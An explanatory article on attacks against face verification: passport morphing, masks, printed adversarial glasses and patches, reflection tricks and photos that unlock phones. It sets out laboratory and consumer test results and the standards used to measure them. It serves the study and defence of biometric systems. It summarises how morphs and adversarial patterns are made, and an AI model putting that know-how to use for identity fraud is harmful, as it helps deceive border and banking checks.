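# Morphing and Presentation Attacks on Face Verification, and What They Show About Testing AI Systems

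## How face verification works and how it is attacked

Face verification software compares a live face with a stored photo to check that a person is who they claim to be. Border agencies use it at passport gates, banks and government services use it to check new customers remotely, and phone owners use it to unlock their screens. The comparison is one-to-one, meaning the software tests a single claimed identity and does not search a database for a name.

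Two ways of defeating face verification have long been publicly documented. In morphing, a fraudster obtains a genuine document with a photo blended from two or more people's faces, and each of those people then matches the photo. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a print, a screen, a mask or some other artefact instead of an ordinary living face. A third method, injection, bypasses the camera and feeds false images directly into the software. Most of the published evidence on all three consists of error rates, and what a rate means depends on which step of the process it describes.

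### From a face to a decision

A traveller at an automated gate puts a passport on the reader, and the gate loads the face photo from the passport's chip. A camera films the traveller. Software finds the face in a video frame, crops it, rotates it until the eyes are level and checks that the image is good enough to use. *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems*, published in 2015 by the EU's border agency, Frontex, describes this sequence and recommends at least ten frames a second and 90 pixels between the centres of the eyes.

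The matcher, the software that compares two face images, then converts the live image and the chip photo into templates. A template is a list of numbers computed from a face so that two photos of the same person give similar lists and photos of different people give different ones. The matcher calculates a similarity score from the two templates, and the gate opens if the score is above the operating threshold, which the operator set in advance. If not, the camera supplies another frame and the matcher tries again until the attempt times out. Each new frame also gives an impostor another chance, so the error rate per visit can be higher than the rate per comparison. A traveller who fails goes to an officer, and the British government's guidance page *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* warns that Border Force may not always explain why.

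The stored photo can be in a government database instead of on a chip. Biometric Update's *UK completes passport-free border trial with biometric e-gates* describes a three-week trial at Manchester Airport in which the gates compared British travellers' faces with government databases, and nobody had to show a passport.

Someone who opens an account from home goes through much the same comparison. The applicant photographs an identity document with a phone and takes a selfie, and the provider's software compares the two faces. The main American rules for this are in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under these rules, the provider must also check that the document is physically present, not a copy on a screen, and that a living person is in front of the camera. The provider should offer a trained human referee to applicants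 who fail the fraud checks.

The check for a living person matters because faces are not secret. Anyone can find a usable photo of most people online, and a good photo of the right person will get a high score from any decent matcher. The matcher tests only whether the sample matches the stored reference. Schuckers (2026), who directs a university research centre on identification technology, therefore treats whether the sample came from a live person as a separate question in the talk *Challenges in Biometrics*.

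### What the threshold trades

Suppose a matcher gives scores from 0 to 100. Ten people compared with their own photos score 91, 88, 84, 79, 76, 72, 68, 63, 57 and 48. Ten people compared with somebody else's photo score 61, 52, 44, 39, 35, 31, 27, 22, 18 and 12. The two groups' scores overlap. This can happen in practice because ageing, injury and poor photos lower the scores of genuine users.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Add one morph of two people, A and B, which scores 69 against A and 67 against B, and moving the threshold has these effects:

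| Accept scores above | False match rate | False non-match rate | Who can use the morph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20% | 0% | A and B |
| 55 | 10% | 10% | A and B |
| 65 | 0% | 30% | A and B |
| 70 | 0% | 40% | neither |

The numbers are invented and much cruder than those of any real matcher, but real matchers show the same pattern. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers and turns away more genuine users. At a threshold of 65, the system accepts no strangers, but both people whose faces were combined in the morph still pass.

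Operators usually set the false match rate first and accept the false rejections that result. Frontex's guidance allows at most 0.1% false accepts and 5% false rejects. NIST is stricter, allowing at most one false match in 10,000 and one false non-match in 100. It also requires one fixed threshold for everyone. Because a single threshold can produce different error rates in different groups, NIST requires that no group's rate be more than 25% worse than the whole population's.

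Frontex recommends that operators calibrate the threshold on real traffic. The gate keeps the chip photos of the last ten travellers, compares each new live face with all ten, and saves the scores. Frontex wants at least 30,000 such comparisons, enough to expect about 30 false accepts at a rate of 0.1%. Each comparison pairs two strangers who used the same gate at about the same time. The resulting rate therefore applies to an attacker who steals a passport at random, not to one who steals the passport of someone who looks similar, let alone one who uses a morph or a mask.

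### The photo, the camera and the data path

An attack on the stored photo begins with the passport application. Many passport offices accept a photo that the applicant supplies, so one of two partners can apply in their own name with a morph, an image that blends both their faces. Free phone apps can produce one, and the office then issues a genuine passport. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a NIST guide for agencies, explain that both people can travel on this passport because each looks enough like the photo to satisfy a border guard and get a high enough score from a matcher. If one can mail the passport to the other abroad, both can enter the same countries. In remote checks, a fraudster can put a morph on a fake document instead. Single-image morph detectors examine only the suspect photo, while differential detectors compare it with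 a photo from a trusted source, such as the gate's own camera.

Morphing differs from the older trick of pasting a new picture over the printed photo in a passport. That may fool an officer, but it doesn't change the photo stored on the chip. Frontex recommends that gates also compare the chip photo with the printed one to catch pasted pictures. But the security printing over the page interferes with this comparison, and about 10% of genuine documents may fail it.

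An attacker at the camera needs an artefact, and artefacts vary widely in the time, skill and equipment they require. Schuckers gives a three-level scale from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies sign-in technology. A layman can prepare an artefact at the lowest level, such as a paper printout or a photo on a phone, in less than a day. The middle level includes paper masks and video of a face that moves and blinks, and takes up to a week and some proficiency. The highest level includes silicone and theatrical masks and deepfake displays, which need experts, special equipment and more than a week.

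Liveness detection defends against presentation attacks. Passive methods look for signs of a fake in the ordinary image. Others provoke a reaction, for instance by flashing random colours of light at the face or asking the user to blink or smile at a given moment. In 2015 Frontex said only that gates "should" have some such mechanism. NIST now makes one compulsory for remote checks that collect a face, and requires that fewer than 7% of impostor attacks succeed. This figure is not comparable with the one in 10,000 limit on false matches, which counts strangers rather than people using artefacts.

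An injection attack inserts false images between the camera and the comparison software. The border agency owns the camera at a gate, but in a remote check the phone belongs to the applicant, who may be the attacker. A virtual camera program, for example, can pass off a prepared video as a live one. NIST states that biometric comparison does not prevent this. Liveness checks help somewhat, because the false video must also pass them, but NIST does not consider them sufficient and also requires providers to look for virtual cameras, device emulators and tampered phones.

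A fraudster can use the same deepfake in a presentation attack, by showing it to the camera on a screen, or in an injection attack, but test laboratories treat the two separately. The international standard for liveness tests, ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), covers only attacks at the capture device. The ballot text for a companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, excludes presentation attack testing because the existing standard covers it. Schuckers still listed the companion as under development in June 2026. Passing a liveness test therefore shows little about how well a vendor's system resists injection attacks.

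Altering a face with make-up before the picture is taken is a presentation attack, according to ISO/IEC's *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025). Editing the picture afterwards counts as image manipulation, which includes morphing.

### Impersonation and evasion

Most of these attacks aim for a match, and ISO/IEC calls the person behind them an impostor. An impostor at a bank harms the victim by using their account or credit. Morphing is unusual because it may not harm either person in the photo. The partner who applied for the passport gives or sells its use to the other, who can then travel under a clean name. The harm falls on the state that relies on the document.

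Other attackers, whom ISO/IEC calls concealers, want to avoid a match. For example, someone on a watchlist might wear a disguise so that a search of the list finds nothing. Avoiding a match usually gains little in one-to-one verification, because a traveller who fails to match is sent to an officer. But ISO/IEC gives the example of someone who is being forced to unlock a device and might want it to reject them. An attacker can also hide their own identity while claiming someone else's.

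The distinction between impersonation and evasion matters when reading results, because raising the threshold makes impersonation harder and evasion easier. An experiment in which printed glasses stop a system from recognising their wearer provides little evidence about whether the wearer could pass as a chosen victim, which is normally much more difficult.

### Misses, false alarms and the worst case

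Liveness detectors and morph detectors can each go wrong in two ways, and the standards use different names for the same two mistakes.

| Plain name | What it measures | Liveness tests | Morph tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack miss rate | share of attacks that pass as genuine | APCER, attack presentation classification error rate | MACER, morphing attack classification error rate |
| False alarm rate | share of genuine users or photos flagged as attacks | BPCER, bona fide presentation classification error rate | BSCER, bona fide sample classification error rate |

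Older morph studies use BPCER where newer ones use BSCER. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, the results page of an ongoing public test of morph detectors, switched to BSCER in June 2025.

A detector's miss rate is informative only alongside its false alarm rate, because a detector can avoid all misses by flagging every photo. NIST's summary of the morph test therefore gives each detector's miss rate at a false alarm rate of 0.003, or three genuine photos in a thousand. The detector's threshold can also affect the choice of the matcher's threshold. Ngan and Grother point out that adding a morph detector to a passport gate will turn back more honest travellers, and that an agency might compensate by making the matcher less strict, which could let more impostors through.

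APCER covers only the liveness check, so a mask that passes as living skin counts as a miss even if the system would then reject it for not resembling the victim. ISO/IEC has a separate measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, which counts an attack only if the complete system accepts it. NIST's 7% limit uses this measure.

ISO/IEC defines APCER for one attack type at a time, where a type means artefacts made by the same method, such as masks of one material. An example from the standard shows why. Two systems are tested against ten types of artefact. System 1 detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, an average of 90%. System 2 detects 85% of each type. System 1 has the higher average, but attackers who learn about the tenth type can beat it every time, while System 2 still detects 85% of attacks of any of the ten types. System 1 would be the better choice only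 if something kept attackers from using the tenth type.

Testers therefore quote the miss rate for the most successful type of attack. ISO/IEC specifies that this be the most successful type within a given attack potential, a measure of the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. A system may do well against everything a layman can make in a day and badly against expert masks, and a buyer needs to know both. Averages work well enough for strangers, because a tester can recruit a representative sample of the public, but no one can assemble a representative sample of artefacts. ISO/IEC notes that for fingerprints, varying the known materials, their thickness and their moisture already gives tens of thousands of possible types, and error rates measured on those would not transfer to the next new material. Even the figure for the worst type covers only the types the tester thought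 of.

### Three questions for the evidence

Operators set a fixed threshold using data on strangers and ordinary users, so a promised rate of one false match in 10,000 holds for people like those. Under attack, the important figure is the share of attacks that score above the threshold, which cannot be estimated from data on strangers, however much is collected. How far an operator can trust an alarm also depends on how rare attacks are.

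Laboratory tests do not capture how attackers adapt. A laboratory measures the artefacts it knows how to make, on a given day, against a given version of the software. According to ISO/IEC, a miss rate above zero proves only that the attack can succeed, and a different tester, or the same one with more practice, might get a higher rate. Real attackers also drop what fails and repeat what works, while a fixed set of test attacks stays the same.

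Ngan and Grother write that the prevalence of morphs is unknown, and that the cases on record came to light through traditional border and immigration work. That work is unlikely to catch a morph good enough to get past both the gate and the officer, so the known cases probably overrepresent people who made some other mistake.

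## Laboratory measurements of morphing against matchers

*The Challenge of Morphing for Border Control* (Busch, Caillebotte and colleagues, 2019) traces the warning about morphing to a 2009 draft ISO/IEC standard, which listed it as a weakness of biometric systems. In 2014, three researchers at the University of Bologna published the first test of morphing on a commercial matcher.

### The Magic Passport

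*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) begins with a story about a criminal who wants to fly but can't use his own passport because he is wanted by the police. He calls a good friend who has no criminal record, and they arrive at an attack in which the friend applies for a passport with a morph of their two faces and the criminal travels on it.

This works only if the matcher at the gate accepts the photo for both men. To find out, the researchers made twelve morphs from a database of face photos. *Morphing Attack Detection* (Raja, Ferrara and colleagues, 2020) lists five pairs of men, five pairs of women, one man with one woman, and one blend of three men. The researchers tried the morphs on two commercial matchers, from Neurotechnology and Luxand. Both matched every morph to every person in it.

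Even if the twelve morphs had been a random sample, twelve successes in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of about 78%. They were not a random sample, because the researchers generated a series of blends for each morph, kept the one that best matched the people in it and retouched it by hand, according to Giunta's *Implementazione e analisi comparativa di tecniche di face morphing detection*, a Bologna master's thesis that Franco supervised. The experiment showed that a careful attacker could beat these two matchers, but measuring how often a typical morph would succeed took much larger sets of images.

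### Making a morph

In the traditional morphing method, software or a person first marks corresponding points on the two faces, called landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. Software then warps both photos so that the landmarks line up, and blends the photos pixel by pixel.

A weight, α, controls how much each person contributes. If a landmark is at position u in the first photo and v in the second, its position in the morph is

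r = (1 − α)u + αv

and, in the simplest version, each pixel of the morph is the same weighted average of the two aligned photos. With α = 0.5 the two people contribute equally. With α = 0.3 the morph is 70% the first person and 30% the second.

Automatic morphs often have visible flaws. Hair, ears and necks usually have no landmarks, so the two photos don't line up there and the blend shows a faint double image. Researchers who need thousands of morphs make most of them automatically, while an attacker needs only one. Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues (2019) warn in *Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks* that research morphs may therefore differ in quality from a real attacker's.

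Newer methods generate the face instead of blending pixels. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real photos. To make a morph, the software finds a numerical code for each of the two faces, averages the codes and generates a new face from the average. *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing* (Ferrara and Franco, 2022) reviews how these methods developed. The first GAN morphs were 64 pixels square, too small for a passport photo. Later ones had enough resolution but didn't always preserve both identities. In one comparison on a single matcher, landmark morphs matched both people 100% of the time and ordinary GAN morphs 65%. Adding a step that penalised the loss of either identity raised the GAN figure to about 94%.

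Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, came next. At a European Association for Biometrics workshop in May 2026, Kiran Raja said that they can produce morphs without the flaws that landmark methods and GANs leave behind, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. Better-looking morphs matter mainly for getting past people and morph detectors, because matchers were already accepting the older kind.

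### Why one photo matches two people

A matcher has to accept photos of the same person taken years apart, in different light and with different cameras. Raja and colleagues describe morphing as exploiting this tolerance.

Templates can be thought of as directions in space, with the angle between two templates measuring how different the faces are. Suppose the templates of two strangers are 90 degrees apart. Two photos of the same person are usually within 40 degrees of each other, but an old passport photo and a badly lit live image might differ by 55. An operator who accepts anything under 60 degrees admits nearly all genuine travellers and rejects the stranger. But a morph whose template is exactly halfway between the two strangers' templates is 45 degrees from each, so both strangers would match it. To prevent this, the operator would have to lower the limit to 45 degrees or less, which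 would also reject the traveller with the old photo.

These numbers are invented. Some real morphs fail because the morph's template doesn't fall exactly in the middle, or because the live image differs from the photo used in the morph, which adds some distance. But the templates of two people who look alike are less than 90 degrees apart, which makes the attack easier.

Scherhag and colleagues illustrate the effect with a commercial matcher at its default threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a false match rate of 0.1%. The two people in the morph scored 0.03 against each other, while four photos of them scored between 0.75 and 0.94 against the morph. This is a single example, but it shows that a matcher can separate two people by a wide margin and still accept one morphed photo for both.

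### The morph match rate

A morph is useful for sharing a passport only if both people match it. Researchers therefore don't count single comparisons. They use the mated morph presentation match rate, MMPMR, which is the share of morphs that all contributors match. For M morphs and a threshold τ,

MMPMR = (1/M) × Σ [ min(S₁, S₂, …) > τ ]

where S₁, S₂ and so on are the scores of the contributors against one morph, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. Only the lowest score counts. Take four morphs and a threshold of 65:

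| Morph | Score of person A | Score of person B | Lowest score | Counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 74 | 74 | yes |
| 2 | 91 | 58 | 58 | no |
| 3 | 69 | 67 | 67 | yes |
| 4 | 61 | 49 | 49 | no |

Two of the four morphs succeed, so the rate is 50%, although five of the eight individual comparisons pass. Morph 2 has the highest score in the table but fails because person B couldn't use the passport. At a threshold of 70, only morph 1 would succeed, and the rate would fall to 25%.

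Testers should compare the morph with a photo of each person other than the one used to make it, since otherwise the test ignores the natural variation between photos. If they have several live photos per person, they must also decide how to count a success. One version of the rate counts a morph if each person matches it at least once, as at a gate that allows several tries. A stricter version requires every photo of both people to match, and can give a very different rate for the same morphs.

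Ferrara and Franco measured the rate on three commercial matchers that had been among the best in NIST's tests. They used the threshold that each vendor's documentation gives for 0.1% false accepts, following Frontex's guidelines for gates. The averages across the three matchers, for morphs in digital form, were:

| Set of morphs | Number of morphs | Weights and live photos | Morph match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
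| BIOLAB-1.0 | 80 | equal weights, retouched by hand | 95.0% |
| AMSL | 2,175 | equal weights | 92.7% |
| MorphDB | 100 | weighted towards one person | 62.7% |
| SOTAMD | 2,045 | mixed weights, live photos from simulated gates | 55.4% |

Printing and scanning the photos, as happens when an applicant hands in a paper photo, made little difference. The rate fell from 62.7% to 61.0% for MorphDB and was 52.2% for the separate printed part of SOTAMD.

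The blend weights explain much of the spread. Within SOTAMD, equal blends matched both people 79.5% of the time and 70:30 blends 31.9%. The angle picture predicts this, because a morph closer to one person is further from the other. But the friend who applies for the passport also has to look enough like the photo to satisfy an official, which is a reason to weight the morph toward the friend's face. The attacker has to balance this against matching both people, and a test that uses only equal blends leaves out that trade-off.

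SOTAMD is probably the best guide to what would happen at a border, because Raja and colleagues built it from 150 people of varied age and ethnicity and included gate photos with uneven lighting. Success rates varied widely around the average, however. The weakest of the three matchers accepted 69% of the digital morphs and the strongest 46%. Morphs of women succeeded 61% of the time and morphs of men 51%. Ferrara and Franco could not disclose the vendors' names, so a border agency can't tell from their results whether its own matcher is the one that accepted 69%.

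### Morphing Attack Potential

The match rate is measured against one matcher, but a passport holder may meet different matchers in different countries and usually gets more than one try at each gate. A second measure, Morphing Attack Potential, accounts for both. Ferrara, Franco and colleagues (2022) introduced it as a table in *Morphing Attack Potential*, and ISO/IEC's 2025 standard on morphing now includes it. The rows give the number of live photos of each person that must match, the columns give the number of systems on which this must happen, and each cell gives the share of morphs that meet both conditions.

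They tried it on all 5,748 SOTAMD morphs, with ten gate photos of each person and four openly available matchers. Part of the resulting table reads:

| Photos that must match, out of 10 | At least 1 system | At least 2 systems | At least 3 systems | All 4 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 39.6% | 16.8% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| at least 5 | 23.4% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| all 10 | 7.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

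The percentages fall from left to right because a morph that fools one system often fails on another. They fall from top to bottom because some morphs match only an occasional frame. The morphs still counted at the bottom right are the most dangerous. The formal definition counts systems separately for each person, so a morph that one system matches to person A and a different system matches to person B counts in the first column, even though neither system accepts both.

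Barely one morph in a hundred beat all four systems, but the table is weak evidence that morphing is a modest problem because the matchers were poor. At the chosen threshold, three of them rejected between 27% and 31% of genuine photos, and the fourth, ArcFace, rejected 6%. Frontex allows 5%. Software that rejects three in ten honest travellers will also reject many morphs, but no airport could use it. Ferrara and colleagues tested open matchers instead of commercial products to avoid revealing the weaknesses of gates in use. The paper recommends using matchers of equal quality that meet the Frontex limits.

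The measure therefore depends heavily on which matchers the tester includes. It is most useful for comparing two ways of making morphs against the same set of matchers, and much less useful for judging how safe borders are.

### Accuracy and vulnerability

Poor matchers reject morphs along with everyone else. NIST's public tests are the best source on what happens to morphs as matchers improve, because vendors keep submitting new versions and NIST measures each one in the same way. It sets the threshold at a false match rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the Frontex figure, and plots each matcher's morph match rate against its false non-match rate on ordinary photos. An ideal matcher would be low on both.

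Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, presented the picture as it stood in November 2022 and picked out several matchers:

| Matcher | Morphs that both people match | Genuine photos rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cybercore-002 | 24% | under 1% | under 25% |
| tinkoff-001 | 11% | 2.4% | 13.4% |
| visteam_003 | 39% | 1.2% | 40.2% |
| visteam_001, "morph resistant" | 4.8% | 11.2% | 16.0% |

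Scherhag and colleagues call the sum in the last column the relative morph match rate. The measure keeps a matcher from getting a low score just by being strict. A matcher that rejects everybody accepts no morphs but still scores 100%, as does one that accepts everybody.

Of the two visteam matchers, the one designed to resist morphs accepted an eighth as many of them as the general-purpose one, but it rejected more than nine times as many genuine photos. NIST's rules for remote identity checks allow one false non-match in 100, and the resistant matcher would far exceed that. Of the four matchers, only cybercore-002 would meet the limit, and it matched about a quarter of the morphs to both people. The tinkoff-001 matcher accepted more than twice as many morphs as the resistant one but rejected only about a fifth as many genuine photos, and its two error rates had the lowest sum of the four.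 These rates can't be compared directly with the 52% to 95% above, because both the morphs and the thresholds were different.

In May 2026 Mei Ngan of NIST showed graphs for five leading developers: Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, their matchers' ordinary miss rates had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs was falling little if at all. Neurotechnology made one of the two matchers that failed on all twelve morphs in 2014.

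The same month, Annalisa Franco gave a slightly more hopeful account of early research with Morphing Attack Potential. Biometric Update reports that face recognition systems appeared to be getting better at dealing with morphs, though the morphs were improving too. This finding and Ngan's may both be right, since they come from different measures and different sets of morphs. Ngan's is stronger evidence on the effect of accuracy because it follows successive products from the same companies over a long period.

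### Why better accuracy did not help

Vendors improve a matcher mainly by making it recognise the same person under worse conditions. Scherhag and colleagues argue that this ability to generalise makes matchers vulnerable, because software that is better at ignoring differences between two photos also more easily ignores the differences between a person and a morph. If this were the whole explanation, vulnerability should have risen as miss rates fell. Ngan's graphs show it staying roughly flat, so the argument seems too strong, but the graphs do support the weaker claim that accuracy on ordinary photos doesn't bring resistance to morphs.

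Part of the reason is how testers and operators choose the threshold. A false match rate of 0.0001 measures only how often the matcher accepts strangers. In the angle example, strangers are 90 degrees apart, so a limit of 60 degrees keeps them out. Suppose a better matcher brings all photos of the same person within 40 degrees. An operator could then tighten the limit to 42 degrees, which would stop the halfway morph at 45 without rejecting any genuine travellers. But an operator who only has to meet a target for strangers has no reason to do this, so the limit stays at 60. The better matcher then rejects fewer genuine travellers but still accepts the morph.

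A real matcher would not separate the groups so cleanly, and a stricter threshold would reject some genuine users. Ferrara and Franco conclude that matchers can hardly reject morphs at the thresholds that gates use. Still, the example suggests that vendors could use some of the gain in accuracy to resist morphs if buyers asked for it. Vendors get no credit for this in the usual figures, one for strangers and one for genuine users, because neither involves a morph.

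In May 2026, NIST's Ngan said that if developers work on "the twins problem", "the morphing problem may naturally go away", according to Biometric Update. Current matchers are bad at telling twins apart. A 2025 NIST presentation shows leading matchers from Idemia and Paravision wrongly matching a pair of twins at a threshold that fewer than one in two million comparisons of strangers would pass. They also matched Ngan with her sister. Telling twins apart also matters beyond morphing, since twins, triplets and other multiples made up about 3% of births in the United States in 2022.

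A matcher that could separate identical twins might plausibly also resist morphs. Twins share the general shape of the face, so the matcher would have to rely on finer details, such as small marks on the skin. A morph has the general shape of both people but only a faded mixture of their details, so it might match neither. However, fine details change with age and disappear in small or compressed photos, and passport photos are both old and small. A matcher that depends on these details might reject more genuine travellers, as the morph-resistant entry of 2022 did. No published morph match rates yet support the idea.

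### From match rates to passports

All these rates assume that the morph is already the reference photo. They give the probability that both people match it, but don't account for how many people try the attack or how many passport offices accept the photo. Suppose an office issues ten million passports and the morph match rate is 50%. If one applicant in a million submits a morph and the office notices none of them, about five usable passports result. If one in ten thousand does, about 500 result, although the match rate is still 50%.

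More laboratory work of this kind can't supply the missing number. The few real attempts that government agencies have reported can't either, because successful attacks are practically impossible to spot, as Ferrara and Franco note.

The choice of morphs adds further uncertainty. Researchers pair people who resemble each other, but nobody knows how closely real accomplices usually resemble the criminals they help. If the resemblance is usually weaker, the laboratory rates are too high. Ferrara and Franco describe an effect that would make the rates too low. A criminal would discard weak morphs and retouch the best one, much as the Bologna group did in 2014, whereas a test set includes the failures in its average.

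## Experiments and public demonstrations with masks, screens and printed accessories

Researchers can make thousands of morphs as image files and run them through a matcher, but someone has to make each mask or pair of printed glasses and present it to a camera. Experiments with these objects therefore usually involve a handful of people or, at most, a few hundred devices, and a reader needs to know how many attempts failed as well as how many worked.

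Some of these objects, such as printed photos and silicone masks, copy the victim's face. Others carry a pattern that software has optimised to mislead a matcher, and need not look like the victim. University groups have done most of the work on optimised patterns, while consumer organisations and journalists have tested copies of faces on commercially available phones.

### Printed glasses

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed coloured patterns and fixed them to ordinary glasses frames. Software designed the patterns by adjusting the colours in small steps, each of which raised a recognition system's estimated probability that the wearer was the chosen victim. This was a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has a complete copy of the system and can calculate how a change to any pixel affects the result.

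Three of the four authors wore the glasses. Each tried to pass as one randomly chosen person on a system that recognised ten people, and as another on a system that recognised 143. For each attempt, the researchers took 30 to 50 photos in a room without outside windows, with the wearer at a fixed distance from the camera.

| Wearer | Target | People the system knew | Photos recognised as the target | Same, with a threshold |
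|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third author | Milla Jovovich | 10 | 88% | 48% |
| Second author | First author | 10 | 88% | 75% |
| First author | Clive Owen | 10 | 16% | 0% |
| Third author | John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| Second author | Colin Powell | 143 | 16% | 0% |
| First author | Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |

Without a threshold, these systems picked the likeliest name from their list. A passport gate doesn't work this way, so the last column is the better guide to face verification. It counts only photos in which the target's probability passed a threshold that accepted about 92% of genuine photos and almost no strangers. With that threshold, two of the six impersonation attempts failed in every photo. An attacker couldn't count on passing as a particular person, but could pick an easy target if there were many possible victims.

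Avoiding recognition was easier. The systems failed to recognise the wearers in 80% to 100% of photos. The researchers reported that one early design did not prevent recognition in any photo, and that they had to give that wearer larger frames.

Sharif and colleagues also tried a black-box attack, in which the attacker sees only the system's answers. They trained Face++, a commercial service, on ten people and attempted four impersonations, three times each. Every attempt succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the attacker and target. But the researchers edited the glasses into digital photos, so they did not test the harder step of fooling Face++ with glasses that someone was wearing.

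### Surviving print, light and movement

In a digital test, Sharif and colleagues could fool a system by changing the pixels of a face by 1.7 units on average, too little for a person to notice. Printing and scanning a pattern changed its pixels by about 23 units, so the printer's errors alone would hide such a small change. The image that reaches the matcher also changes as the wearer turns, moves and stands in different light.

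Attackers deal with this by optimising over many versions of the scene at once. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced a general method called expectation over transformation. The software simulates a range of viewpoints and conditions, and looks for the pattern with the best average result across all of them. Suppose a matcher accepts scores above 65 and the attacker has two candidate patterns:

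| Pattern | Facing the camera | Head turned | Dim light | After printing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to one photo | 95 | 40 | 50 | 35 | 55 |
| Tuned to the average | 72 | 70 | 68 | 74 | 71 |

The numbers are invented. The pattern tuned to one photo gets the highest single score but passes only when the wearer faces the camera, while the one tuned to the average passes every time with a lower top score.

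Averaging over varied images makes an attack robust only to the changes that the attacker includes. Sharif and colleagues optimised over several photos of each wearer and shifted the frames slightly at random, then tested the glasses under similar indoor conditions. They left tests with street cameras, where light and distance are uncontrolled, to later work.

### Attacks on newer matchers

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) reports that glasses of this kind fail against newer matchers such as ArcFace. Later researchers have tried other objects.

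*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a printed grey patch worn on the forehead. The researchers designed one patch for all wearers, using only the similarity scores that ArcFace returned for about 10,000 to 20,000 queries. Ten people then wore the patch while walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, an open matcher not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

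The ArcFace result is much better evidence than the FaceNet result that optimising the patch matters. In digital tests, the optimised patch defeated ArcFace 81% of the time, while a piece of a stranger's forehead pasted onto the face defeated it 6% of the time. For FaceNet, the rates were 86% and 68%. The video results don't include an error rate for the same ten people without the patch, so some of the errors may have happened anyway. The patch only helps its wearer avoid recognition, which is of little use at a passport gate.

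Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, attempted impersonation with an old theatre illusion, in which a sheet of glass reflects a second image into the scene. The camera records the attacker's face with the victim's reflected over it. Their highest success rate was 33% of frames, against ArcFace. But they had set the false match rate at 5%, and ArcFace matched only 7% of frames to the victim. Another 25% matched some third person who had no part in the attack, which is useless to someone claiming a particular identity. At a false match rate of 1%, the five matchers they tested gave these results:

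| Matcher | Frames matched to the victim | Frames matched to a third person | Videos with at least one accepted frame, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2 |
| AdaFace | 5.5% | 0.0% | 22 |
| buffalo_l | 7.3% | 0.0% | 27 |
| VGG-Face | 2.8% | 0.4% | 19 |
| ArcFace | 0.0% | 13.5% | 81 |

The last column applies to systems that try one frame after another, such as passport gates. Against buffalo_l, the attack succeeded in 7% of frames but 27% of videos, and in all of those videos the match was to the victim. However, the test allowed a false match rate of 1%, which is ten times the Frontex limit and a hundred times NIST's. Fitzsimmons and Czajka say that a much stricter setting might require a stronger reflection and different equipment.

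Fitzsimmons and Czajka used a photo on a laptop screen instead of living attackers, and they argue that real people would have given the same results. Using a photo weakens their claim that the reflection also gets past liveness detection. The three detectors they tried passed 80% to 96% of frames with a strong reflection, but they also passed 90% to 95% of frames with no reflection, which showed only a face on a laptop screen. Those frames were already presentation attacks, so the detectors were failing even without the reflection.

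### Photos held up to phones

Consumer organisations have run a much simpler test, in which they register a person's face on a new phone and then hold a photo of that person up to it. The main published rounds come from Consumentenbond, the Dutch consumers' association, and Which?, its British counterpart.

| Organisation and period | Phones tested | Phones a photo opened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
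| Consumentenbond, January 2019 | 110 | 42 | 38% |
| Which?, August 2022 to 2023 | 48 | 19 | 40% |
| Which?, October 2022 to March 2026 | 208 | 133 | 64% |
| Consumentenbond, June 2023 to July 2026 | 133 | 92 | 69% |

Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo* reports that testers in the 2023 round used an office printer, plain paper and pictures that weren't of particularly high resolution. Consumentenbond used a good portrait photo in 2019 but disclosed less about its test, and WeLiveSecurity (2019), a security news site, found few details of the method or the picture. Android Authority's *Face unlock easily defeated with photo in over 30 smartphone models* (2019) points out that the 110 phones included regional and dual-SIM versions of the same model, so there were fewer than 110 distinct designs.

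The share of phones that fail appears to have risen, but this is weak evidence that phones got worse, because both organisations choose which models to review and the result depends on the mix. The two Which? rounds also overlap. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* gives yearly failure rates for Which? of 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, which looks more like fluctuation than a steady trend. The figures do show that the problem had not gone away by itself after 2019.

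A high price does not guarantee secure face recognition. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) lists a €1,300 Oppo and a €1,250 Samsung among the phones that Consumentenbond unlocked. Apple and Google were the only makers whose phones all passed. Apple's Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots to map the depth of the face, and a flat print has no depth to map. But Google's recent Pixels pass with an ordinary two-dimensional camera and better software, and Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones passed after the S25 range had failed. Phone makers can evidently fix this without hardware like Apple's.

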